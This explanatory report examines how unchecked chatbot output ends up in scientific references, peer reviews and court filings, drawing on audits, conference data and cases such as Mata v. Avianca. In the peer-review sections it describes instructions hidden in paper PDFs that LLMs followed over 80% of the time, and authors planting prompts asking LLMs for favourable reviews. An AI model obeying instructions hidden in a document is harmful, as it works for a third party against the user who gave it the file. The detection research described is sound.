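These objections are strongest against a single high figure from an automated audit. They explain much less of the increase over time, since people also mistyped titles and databases also had gaps in 2021. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references and, after a conservative manual check, confirmed 30 as fabricated, all in the most recent part of the dataset. At SIGCSE TS, the conference with the most cases, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

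LLMs are the most likely cause of most of this increase, but Topaz and colleagues also list paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. Badalova and Mayr point out that neither the Lancet audit nor the one by Zhao and colleagues establishes the origin of any particular invented reference.

The steepest increase in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Maxim Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, attributed the delay to the 100 to 200 days that biomedical papers usually take from submission to publication, in an interview with 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprint archives, which have no such delay. They suggest that the increase came with AI search and research assistants, which gather and format references. If so, web access may have encouraged authors to rely on chatbots for references before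 it made those references dependable.

### What gets past moderators and journals

In the calculation for leftover phrases, the chance that a phrase gets past the gatekeepers was unknown. Zhao and colleagues estimated that chance for invented references at two points.

The first is arXiv's moderation, which screens preprints before they go online but isn't designed to check reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of non-existent citations pass this screening, based on data from 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. Moderators don't systematically look for invented references, so they were probably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults. The 78.8% is therefore roughly the share that passes when no one is responsible for checking references.

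Journal publication is the second chance to remove an invented reference. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references through to journal publication, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions. By then the authors had prepared a manuscript for a journal, and in most cases reviewers and editors had examined it.

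That figure covers only papers that a journal accepted. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. If one of those submissions had been posted first as a preprint and was never published elsewhere, its rejection would not count as a success for the journal, because there would be no published version to compare with the preprint. Some unmatched references are also real works missing from the databases, and journals are right to keep them. Both effects could make journals look less effective than they are.

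Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, thinks publishers catch a large proportion of problematic citations. He says his company's tool flags about ten times as many when it screens submissions as when it analyses publications. His company sells such screening, and the difference may partly reflect the many bad manuscripts that journals reject for reasons unrelated to their references. Still, the two findings are compatible, because journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts but rarely repair the reference lists of those they accept.

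Reviewers for ACL 2026, a language technology conference, spotted many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected those submissions. Yet final checks after peer review turned up over 100 more papers, already accepted, that cited non-existent work. In its statement, ACL says that human experts confirmed each case, and the organisers rejected these papers as well.

A survey by Xu and colleagues suggests why reviewers miss so many invented references. Of the 94 researchers who gave valid responses, 30 answered the questions for reviewers. Seven of the 30 said they check the reference section carefully, 18 skim it and five don't check it. When asked what they look for, 28 mentioned missing related work, but only ten mentioned whether the cited papers exist. Two said they frequently click links in the references to verify them.

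Thirty people are too few for a reliable percentage, and they chose to take part. But their answers fit the ordinary view that a reviewer reads a reference list to see whether the authors know the field. Of all 94 respondents, 86 said that authors are primarily responsible for ensuring references are genuine. Most reviewers, then, probably never thought it was their duty to look up each reference.

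Higher-impact journals do not reliably filter out invented references either. Zhao and colleagues sorted the PubMed Central journals by impact and found that the rate of invented references was lowest in the top tenth and highest in the bottom tenth, with no consistent trend in between.

### Reading without checking

Checking references is mainly the authors' job, and many admit they don't always do it. In the same survey, 39 of the 94 respondents (41.5%) said they had copied a reference from the internet in BibTeX, a format for typesetting software, without checking its content; 13 did so often and 26 rarely. The question did not mention AI, so the answers may reflect a habit older than chatbots. An author used to pasting references from Google Scholar, where most are real, may treat a chatbot's references the same way.

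The survey's answers about AI were much more reassuring. Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 65 said they always check a reference against an outside source, even when it looks perfect. Thirteen had cited a paper suggested by AI without reading its full text. Xu and colleagues suspect that people overstated how careful they were, which is likely in a survey about citation errors.

An author can check references and still miss a false one. Topaz told 林 that the idea for the Lancet audit came from such an experience. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that these systems invent things, had checked all the citations. The journal's editor then queried one of them. The chatbot had added a citation of a nonexistent paper, and Topaz had missed it. This is Topaz's own account, but it shows how checking can fail if the text changes afterwards or the check is less thorough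 than it seems.

Cabanac found a garbled citation of one of his own preprints in a dentistry paper. A co-author of that paper told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped identify references, "which were all independently reviewed and verified". The co-author said the garbled citation had entered the paper by accident during drafting.

Formatting alone can create a false reference. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors said they had given PubMed identifiers to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and asked it to turn them into formatted references. They did not verify the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. They may well have read the papers they meant to cite and every sentence of their own commentary, but they probably did not read the finished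 reference list closely, because they could have noticed that the titles were not the ones they had chosen. Authors who got their titles from a chatbot in the first place, as those of the *PLOS ONE* paper may have done, could not have noticed the error this way.

Most of the affected papers look more like the result of lapses than of wholesale fabrication. Topaz said in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* that 91% of them had only one or two fabricated references. He thought many of these were "likely honest mistakes" by authors who had not verified an AI tool's output. Some commenters on the article objected that failing to verify is itself misconduct, but both they and Topaz accept that the authors did not check properly.

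Despite these objections, a confirmed invention still shows that nobody, from the authors to the copyeditors, successfully checked that reference in its final form, whether or not they read the text. Counting inventions also understates how many references go unchecked, because a chatbot's real references look the same whether or not anyone looked them up. If a chatbot invents a share *h* of its references and an author pastes them all in without checking, there are (1 − *h*)/*h* unchecked real references for each invented one. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, invented nearly 20% of the references in six literature reviews. At that rate, there would be about four unchecked real references for each invented one.

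At 5%, there would be 19. Models with web search may already be in that range, although the best evidence covers web addresses, not full references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited. As models improve, the number of invented references could fall even if authors check no more than before.

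Some real references will be cited for claims they don't contain, an error that Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented references and harder to detect. Software can confirm that a work exists, but finding this error requires comparing the claim with the work's text.

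## How many peer reviewers paste in what a chatbot wrote?

Some peer reviewers leave the whole review to a chatbot. The firmest count comes from ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. Its organisers found chatbot output in about 1.5% of the reviews by people who had agreed not to use an LLM at all, and that figure is a minimum. At ICLR 2026, another large machine learning conference, a commercial detector classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Neither figure measures how many reviewers read what they pasted.

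### Reviews with the chatbot's words left in

Leftover chatbot text turns up in peer reviews as well as in papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) links to a list titled "Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing". Most journals keep reviews confidential, so outsiders have few chances to find it. But ICLR publishes its reviews, and in November 2025 authors began sharing odd ones online.

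A blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, collects some of the best-known examples. One reviewer pasted in a chatbot's answer word for word, including its preamble. Another complained that a paper had too much empty space, probably because an LLM failed to process the figures and treated them as blank space. A third wrote that key information was missing when it was in the paper, and the authors eventually withdrew their submission.

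A reviewer has to read both the paper and their own review. The preamble is strong evidence that the first reviewer didn't read the review before submitting it, though they may have studied the paper. The second reviewer may well have read the complaint about empty space and found it reasonable, but is unlikely to have checked it against the paper, where the figures would have been easy to see. The claim about missing information is the weakest evidence, because reviewers overlooked things in papers long before they had chatbots.

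### The ICML test

ICML 2026 received 24,661 submissions and had 17,886 reviewers. Many of the reviewers were reciprocal reviewers, authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. The conference had two policies on LLMs. The conservative policy banned them at every stage, except for incidental use in tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own wording, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Both policies required reviewers to read each paper's whole main text and held them responsible for everything in the review.

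Reviewers stated a preference beforehand, and the organisers applied the ban only to those who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organisers then checked for violations:

1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any LLM given the file to include both phrases in the review.
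3. They searched the submitted reviews for the phrases.
4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

The organisers found 795 violations by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. Agarwal and colleagues put this at about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews written under the permissive policy. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban, which makes the rate 1.5%. The share of reviewers caught at least once was higher, at about 4.5% of the roughly 11,300 people (63% of all reviewers) who worked under the ban.

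Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. Reviewers under the ban averaged between four and five reviews each, and in trials before the deadline most LLMs followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. If all 506 had pasted chatbot text into every review, most of them would have been caught in more than half. Apparently most of them pasted it into only some of their reviews, or changed the others enough to remove the phrases.

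The organisers deleted the 795 reviews and removed the 51 reviewers from the pool, along with everything those reviewers had written. They also rejected every paper whose designated reciprocal reviewer had broken the ban. This affected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions.

### The chance of a false accusation

With penalties like these, the organisers needed to be sure that nobody had written the two phrases by coincidence. They used a method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which draws the phrases at random so that the false alarm rate does not depend on assumptions about how people write. A test that looked for words LLMs favour would repeatedly flag an innocent person who happened to write that way.

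Suppose a human-written review happens to contain *m* of the *N* phrases in the dictionary. The organisers' draw had nothing to do with the review, so the chance that a single drawn phrase is among them is *m*/*N*. With two drawn phrases, both must be among them:

chance of a false match = *m*(*m* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases has about 14.4 billion possible pairs. A review that contains eight of the phrases contains 28 pairs, so the chance that it includes one randomly chosen pair is about one in 500 million.

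Even a tiny chance of a false flag adds up over tens of thousands of reviews, so Rao and colleagues limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of falsely flagging even one review in the whole set. This rate is at most the sum of the chances for the individual reviews. If all 53,000 reviews under the ban had contained eight dictionary phrases (a made-up number), the sum would be 53,000 × 28 / 14.4 billion, or about 0.0001. The rate that Agarwal and colleagues calculated for the actual reviews is also 0.0001, which means there was about a one in 10,000 chance that coincidence produced even one of the 795 flags.

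The Bonferroni correction, the usual way to allow for many tests, can fail here. It divides the permitted error rate equally among the reviews. Suppose the organisers draw one phrase from a dictionary of 100,000, test 10,000 reviews and accept a 1% chance of at least one false alarm (the family-wise error rate). The chance of a false alarm for each review can then be at most one in a million. But a review that contains just one dictionary phrase has a one in 100,000 chance of matching the drawn phrase by accident. That exceeds the limit, so the organisers could never flag anyone.

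Rao and colleagues add up the matches across all the reviews instead. If 50 of the 10,000 reviews contain one dictionary phrase each and the others contain none, the total risk is 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%, and the organisers can go ahead. If the total risk is above the limit, they set aside the reviews or phrases with the most matches until it falls below. In a trial on more than ten thousand reviews, the method raised no false alarms.

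The guarantee covers only flags that arise by coincidence, and doesn't establish how much of a flagged review the LLM wrote. Some reviewers may have written a full review and then given it to an LLM, together with the paper, to improve the English. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) found in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that an LLM can add new content when a reviewer uploads the paper for polishing. A reviewer who used an LLM this way broke the ban, but did much more of the work than someone who pasted in a complete review written by an LLM.

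### How much copying the test missed

Agarwal and colleagues write that the test may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses", where a reviewer gives the PDF to an LLM and pastes in the result. The test was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so some reviewers may have been more careful than usual. LLMs that ignored the instruction explain little of what the test missed. If one in five ignored it, the rate of direct copying would rise only from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

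Kim and colleagues also measured LLM use at the same conference by surveying reviewers anonymously afterwards and by running samples of reviews through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The Pangram figures below are for reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a policy.

| What was counted at ICML 2026 | LLMs banned | Some LLM use allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
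| Survey respondents who said they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Only the first row is about copying. The survey row includes anyone who used an LLM once, perhaps to have a theorem explained. Pangram's row includes reviews it classed as mixed, some of which a person wrote and an LLM polished. Both uses broke the ban, but neither means that a reviewer pasted in a chatbot's opinion of the paper.

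Still, the test probably missed a lot of copying. Among the survey respondents who were allowed some LLM use, 16.2% admitted having an LLM draft an outline or parts of a review, which their policy prohibited. The hidden phrases turned up in only 2.9% of the reviews by this group. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one counts people and the other counts reviews, and a reviewer can use an LLM's outline without copying any sentences. But with that much drafting, pasted text would probably appear in more than 2.9% of the reviews.

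The ban reduced LLM use. Among randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 13 percentage points fewer reviews as AI-generated or mixed under the ban. The hidden-phrase rates can't establish this effect, because reviewers who accepted a ban may already have been less keen on LLMs, a problem that random assignment removes. About half the reviews in the banned group still had signs of AI. Some of those reviewers may have used only a permitted grammar checker, but 165 of the 732 survey respondents under the ban admitted using an LLM.

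### Whether the reviewers read what they pasted

The hidden phrases are poor evidence of whether reviewers read what they pasted, because Rao and colleagues wanted phrases that reviewers would not easily notice. A more conspicuous phrase would be better evidence. In one version, they instructed LLMs to open the review by citing an invented source, and LLMs did so 98.6% of the time when the instruction was in white text. A reviewer who read that opening might have wondered who the cited researchers were.

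Agarwal and colleagues say they are reporting only that the flagged reviewers used an LLM after agreeing not to, and are not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. They make no claim about whether the reviewers read the LLM's output.

Kim and colleagues asked reviewers who had used an LLM how carefully they had read and verified its output. Of 656 reviewers, 83.7% said "very carefully" or "extremely carefully". The other 16.3%, just over a hundred people, chose a weaker answer. When asked about their finished reviews, 17.4% of 654 did not say they stood behind all the substantive claims. One respondent admitted not feeling like the full owner of the review.

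These answers probably make reviewers look more careful than they were. Only 1,486 people completed the survey, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented among them. The organisers had also excluded everyone caught by the hidden phrases, the people most likely to have pasted without reading. The survey suggests that a sizeable minority of LLM users checked less than they should have, but it gives no estimate of how many read nothing, because even those who read an LLM's answer only moderately carefully did read it.

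Reviewers did not always read carefully before LLMs either, so it would be wrong to assume they did when judging pasted reviews. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Some of the other reviewers may have read the passage but not understood it well enough to see the flaw.

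### A detector's estimate for ICLR

The much higher figure for ICLR 2026 comes from Pangram itself. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the conference's reviews after a researcher offered a bounty for doing so. The company's EditLens model sorted the reviews into five categories, from fully human-written, through three degrees of AI editing, to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as having some AI involvement.

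As a negative control, Emi ran the same model on ICLR's reviews from 2022, which people would have written without ChatGPT, so the model should have flagged none. It misclassified about one review in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and one in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited, and it classified none as fully AI-generated.

The control is good evidence that the model rarely misclassifies ordinary human writing as a chatbot's. It doesn't test how the model classifies reviews that a person wrote and an LLM then polished, because few if any of the 2022 reviews would have been produced that way. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs for spelling and grammar, so the 21% could include some of these polished reviews.

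Saha and colleagues tested that case by having LLMs improve the grammar and flow of 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, without changing the content, and running the results through five detectors. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated rather than mixed. It identified 98.3% of the reviews that an LLM had written from scratch and flagged none of the untouched human reviews, though some of the human reviews may have been in its training data. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% may be too high.

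This error alone would not lower the estimate much. Suppose that every ICLR review not fully written by an LLM was written by a person and then polished by an LLM. If Emi's model made errors at the rates Saha and colleagues found, a result of 21% would mean that LLMs had fully written about 19% of the reviews. The error could be larger in practice, because Pangram raised more false alarms when the reviewer uploaded the paper or did not tell the LLM to preserve the content.

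Reviewers who decide what to say and have an LLM write it up are a less clear case. Saha and colleagues imitated this by having LLMs expand about 160 words of a human reviewer's main points into reviews of nearly 680 words. In the ICML survey, 22.8% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM to expand notes into full text. It is reasonable for a detector to label such reviews AI-generated, since an LLM chose most of the words. But the opinion of the paper may still be the reviewer's, and the reviewer has probably read the paper.

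Emi argues that reviewers are delegating their judgement as well, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. If reviewers were only using LLMs to express their own views, Emi would expect the average scores to be the same. But reviewers who use LLMs may differ from the rest in other ways. For example, they might know the subject less well and be reluctant to give a low score. At ICML, papers that the organisers randomly moved from the permissive policy to the LLM ban received an average score of 3.31 out of 6, compared with 3.32 for those that stayed. This is only weak evidence against Emi, since the ban had a modest effect on LLM use and a small difference in scores would have been hard to detect.

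Pangram has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI detection, and Emi's article ends by calling on conferences and publishers to adopt it. An independent test by Saha and colleagues supports Pangram's main claim, that it can tell fully human reviews from fully generated ones. The test does not justify treating every review in the top category as one that nobody wrote or read.

In its first response, ICLR said it would use detectors only to find reviews worth a closer look, and would rely on area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, to identify the bad ones. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected. The organisers then ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. According to its retrospective, ICLR (2026) asked area chairs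 to consider the flag as one aspect of a review's quality, much as they would consider a review's being very short. It said it would exclude people who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews from future reviewing.

ICML punished people for breaking a promise, even if their reviews were good, whereas ICLR wanted to punish bad reviewing and spare people whose LLM-assisted reviews were sound. ICLR's approach is closer to what authors care about, but it depends on area chairs reading the flagged reviews closely enough to judge them. ICLR had more than 76,000 reviews that year, and its organisers said human judgement alone could not find the problematic ones consistently.

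### The dispute over hidden prompts at NeurIPS

NeurIPS followed ICML in using hidden instructions, and some of its reviewers objected. NeurIPS (2026) planned an experiment in which every reviewer could use a conference-supplied LLM on some papers and no LLM on others. It barred outside chatbots, mainly to keep submissions confidential. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

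Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, called this "a trap that presumes bad faith" and said it damages the trust that peer review depends on. Auer noticed a hidden instruction in the first of eight assigned papers, assumed the authors had put it there, and rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding instructions in a second paper and reading about them on Reddit, but worried that other reviewers might have penalised innocent authors.

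The mistake was natural, because some authors do hide instructions in their papers asking an LLM for a favourable review. Retraction Watch reported in November 2026 that such prompts had appeared in published papers. NeurIPS forbids authors to hide them, so a reviewer who finds one has good reason to suspect the authors. The organisers told The Transmitter that they were replying to every reviewer who reported a hidden instruction and asking them not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who lowers the score without reporting it won't get that reply.

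Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' version of her own. She called the prompts a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review, and said reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure". There is some support for this in the ICML survey, where many reviewers who admitted improper LLM use blamed their workload. Submissions to the conference had nearly quadrupled in three years.

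Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, defended the approach as "viable and feasible". Shah is not a neutral source, having helped to devise the method, served as ICML's scientific integrity chair and shared the procedure with NeurIPS. Shah said the ICML test had "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews without any effort. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, several respondents praised the test, but the most common view was that any rule on LLM use would be extremely hard to enforce.

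Whether the test accuses innocent reviewers depends on how NeurIPS chose its phrases, and Auer's and Atito's objections do not show that it does. The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as one example, which a person could easily write without help. The argument by Rao and colleagues would still apply if the organisers drew several phrases at random for each paper and required all of them to appear, but not if they used the same few ordinary phrases for every paper. The organisers declined to discuss the details, saying that this would make the test less effective.

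NeurIPS does not appear to have published results by early December 2026, so outsiders can't yet compare how many reviewers it caught with how many papers suffered because a reviewer blamed the authors for the organisers' prompt.

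## Why do lawyers and courts issue documents citing cases that do not exist?

Invented cases get into court documents because nobody looks them up before filing. Often the person who signs assumes that a colleague or the software got them right. Court records are better evidence about this than published papers, because judges can question people under oath about what they read. In the best-documented incident, the lawyer who signed had read the document but none of the decisions it cited.

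Responsibility for checking is also clearer in court than at a journal. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a civil case, lawyer or not, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as they know, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their position. So every civil filing in a US federal court has at least one person with a duty to check it.

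### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this deadline, and they needed earlier court decisions to support that argument.

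In *Mata v. Avianca*, a June 2023 sanctions opinion, Judge P. Kevin Castel described how two lawyers at the same firm divided the work. Steven Schwartz did the research and wrote the brief. But he could not practise in the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed and filed it.

Schwartz had always worked in state courts, and the firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", it invented cases. Schwartz saw only summaries and excerpts, never a full decision, and quoted from them in the brief.

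LoDuca signed the brief on 1 March, declaring under penalty of perjury that it was true. He had read it, but testified that he was looking for "a flow" and large grammatical errors. He did not open any of the cited decisions, and there was no evidence that he had asked Schwartz about the research. Reading more slowly would probably not have exposed the invented citations, because they had the same form as real ones.

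Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but assumed the decisions were unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Yet he had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. Castel could not tell whether he had searched before the brief or only before the next filing.

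Castel searched for the cases too, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away. Schwartz then drafted an affidavit and attached supposed copies or excerpts of eight of the nine. LoDuca looked it over and signed it under oath.

The lawyers first admitted on 25 May that ChatGPT had made up cases, after Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. Six of the eight attached decisions did not exist. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake decision. If they had admitted this in March or April, he wrote, the record "would look quite different".

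LoDuca trusted Schwartz and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT, which is enough to explain the brief of 1 March but not the April affidavit, which they filed after their opponents and Judge Castel had all failed to find the cases. Castel concluded that both men had acted in bad faith, because LoDuca had made no inquiry and Schwartz had strong reason to think that *Varghese* did not exist but avoided confirming it.

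Castel found that, except for one case and part of another, the real cases in the brief did not support the points for which Schwartz had cited them. Reading the decisions would have exposed this too.

### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was about them. His page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November he had identified 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

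In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. He leaves out accusations that no court ruled on, and does not try to track every fake citation.

The latest breakdown comes from Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that counted the entries in Charlotin's downloadable file on 12 October. The database then had 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 (68%) were from the United States. That share partly reflects where Charlotin can look, since he told Robert that US court information is more accessible. The US cases divide as follows:

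| Who relied on the invented material | US cases | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as judges and expert witnesses | about 20 | about 1% |

Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, while others recorded only warnings or orders to explain. The courts often didn't know which AI tool was involved. In 466 of the 587 entries, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

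The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. Better detection accounts for some of this. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and he was less likely to learn of a decision from 2023 than one issued after his database became well known. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to suspect AI immediately when they can't find a cited case, whereas in 2023 Castel called the submission of fake cases unprecedented.

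Most of the increase is probably real, though, because lawyers were looking up their opponents' cases long before ChatGPT, and a decision that nobody could find would have caused trouble then too. People also use AI for far more court documents than they used to. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare for US federal courts* describes a test in which researchers ran 1,600 random federal complaints through the AI detector Pangram. Pangram flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

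The quarterly count has started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, but some of it may disappear as he adds older decisions to the database. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but held only 117 for the fourth quarter at that point, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters.

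The errors may also be getting harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a US appeals court, which wrote in February that the problem now often takes the form of "false quotes" and misstated law. When a false quote is attributed to a real case, an opponent has to read the case to discover that the quotation is missing. As with references in papers, a falling count of nonexistent cases need not mean that anyone checks more.

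The database gives only a minimum count. A case enters it only if somebody looks up the citation, the court hears of the problem, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Judges can't be relied on to look up citations. In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, a judge in one of the busiest US court divisions wrote of "scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations".

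Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates a rate in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It divided the more than 955 US cases then documented by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and got one in 41,000. Clio acknowledges that the count covers only fabrications that somebody caught. The denominator is also a problem because it includes cases in which nobody used AI, and presumably many in which nobody cited an earlier decision.

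Charlotin doesn't consider invented cases a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. That is reasonable for litigation in general, but it doesn't show how often people who use AI for a filing fail to check its output.

### Who files them

Most of the US cases involve people without a lawyer. In a passage quoted by Simon Willison, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn called it "a scandal" that AI tools had failed so many of them. She said it was no wonder they depend on free or cheap AI tools, since most people in the country cannot afford a lawyer.

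A person without legal training can read a brief several times and have no reason to doubt a case in it. Free websites, which Schwartz knew about, let anyone enter a citation and see the decision. But a person acting alone may not know that checking is necessary, and has no colleague to point it out.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined the lawyers in 114 US cases from Charlotin's database. About half the cases involved solo practitioners, and another 40% involved small firms. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026) also puts the combined share at 90%, and reports that 56% of the filings came from the plaintiff's side. It suggests that large firms avoid the problem because they have research databases and review procedures.

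These percentages don't establish that lawyers in small firms are more careless. A commenter in an online discussion of *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* pointed out that if small firms and solo lawyers also file 90% of all briefs, firm size makes no difference. Large firms may also be more likely to find and correct their errors before a judge writes about them.

Banning ChatGPT would not solve the problem, because other AI tools also invent material. Vaquill found that only 117 of the lawyer entries named a tool. About half of those named ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 named a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw or Lexis. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found invented material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research systems that look up sources before writing. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated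 Case Law Incidents* (2026) found Grammarly among the tools named in the database.

Some people may not realise that they are using a chatbot. In November 2026, *The Guardian* reported that a senior prosecutor in England, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. According to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called Dhillon's explanation of how it got into the argument "unsatisfactory". Most other British cases that year involved people representing themselves. Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by late October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

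### Did anyone read the filings?

Leftover chatbot text would be the best evidence that nobody read a filing, but Charlotin's database is a poor place to look for it because its entries classify false content, such as fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented decisions. A brief that began with a chatbot's greeting would not qualify if its citations were all real and accurate.

Even a person who files a document written by a chatbot may have read it carefully. In January 2026, according to Charlotin, a federal court in Michigan refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a woman representing herself had produced with ChatGPT. The report contained false citations and misstated the law. But she had filed it as a document in its own right, so she evidently wanted the court to see it and may have read all of it.

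Text that makes no sense is better evidence, and the Mata case has plenty of it. The invented *Varghese* decision first describes a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then one by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. The plaintiff files for one kind of bankruptcy and is later in another, and the text stops without a conclusion. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

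LoDuca, who swore to the affidavit, testified that he had read it and "saw the cases that were attached to it". Castel thought that the opening passages of *Varghese* alone would have revealed the problem, so LoDuca almost certainly did not read them with any attention. It is less clear what Schwartz did. He said that the cases had "detailed fact patterns and legal analysis that sounded authentic", which suggests that he had at least skimmed them. Perhaps he checked whether they sounded like court decisions.

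### The reasons lawyers give

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected the explanations that lawyers gave to courts. The lawyers blamed IT trouble, family emergencies, poor judgement, assistants and illness, among other things. Most of the explanations amount to not knowing that AI invents cases, relying on someone else, or not having enough time.

A California lawyer, an example of the first, told the court he had not known that generative AI often fabricates legal sources, and so had not "manually" verified the quotations. Schwartz said much the same. Many people could honestly have said this in March 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old, but the excuse has become weaker every year. Carla Wale, who directs a law library at the University of Washington, told WYSU (2026) that she is surprised lawyers still do this "when it's been in the news".

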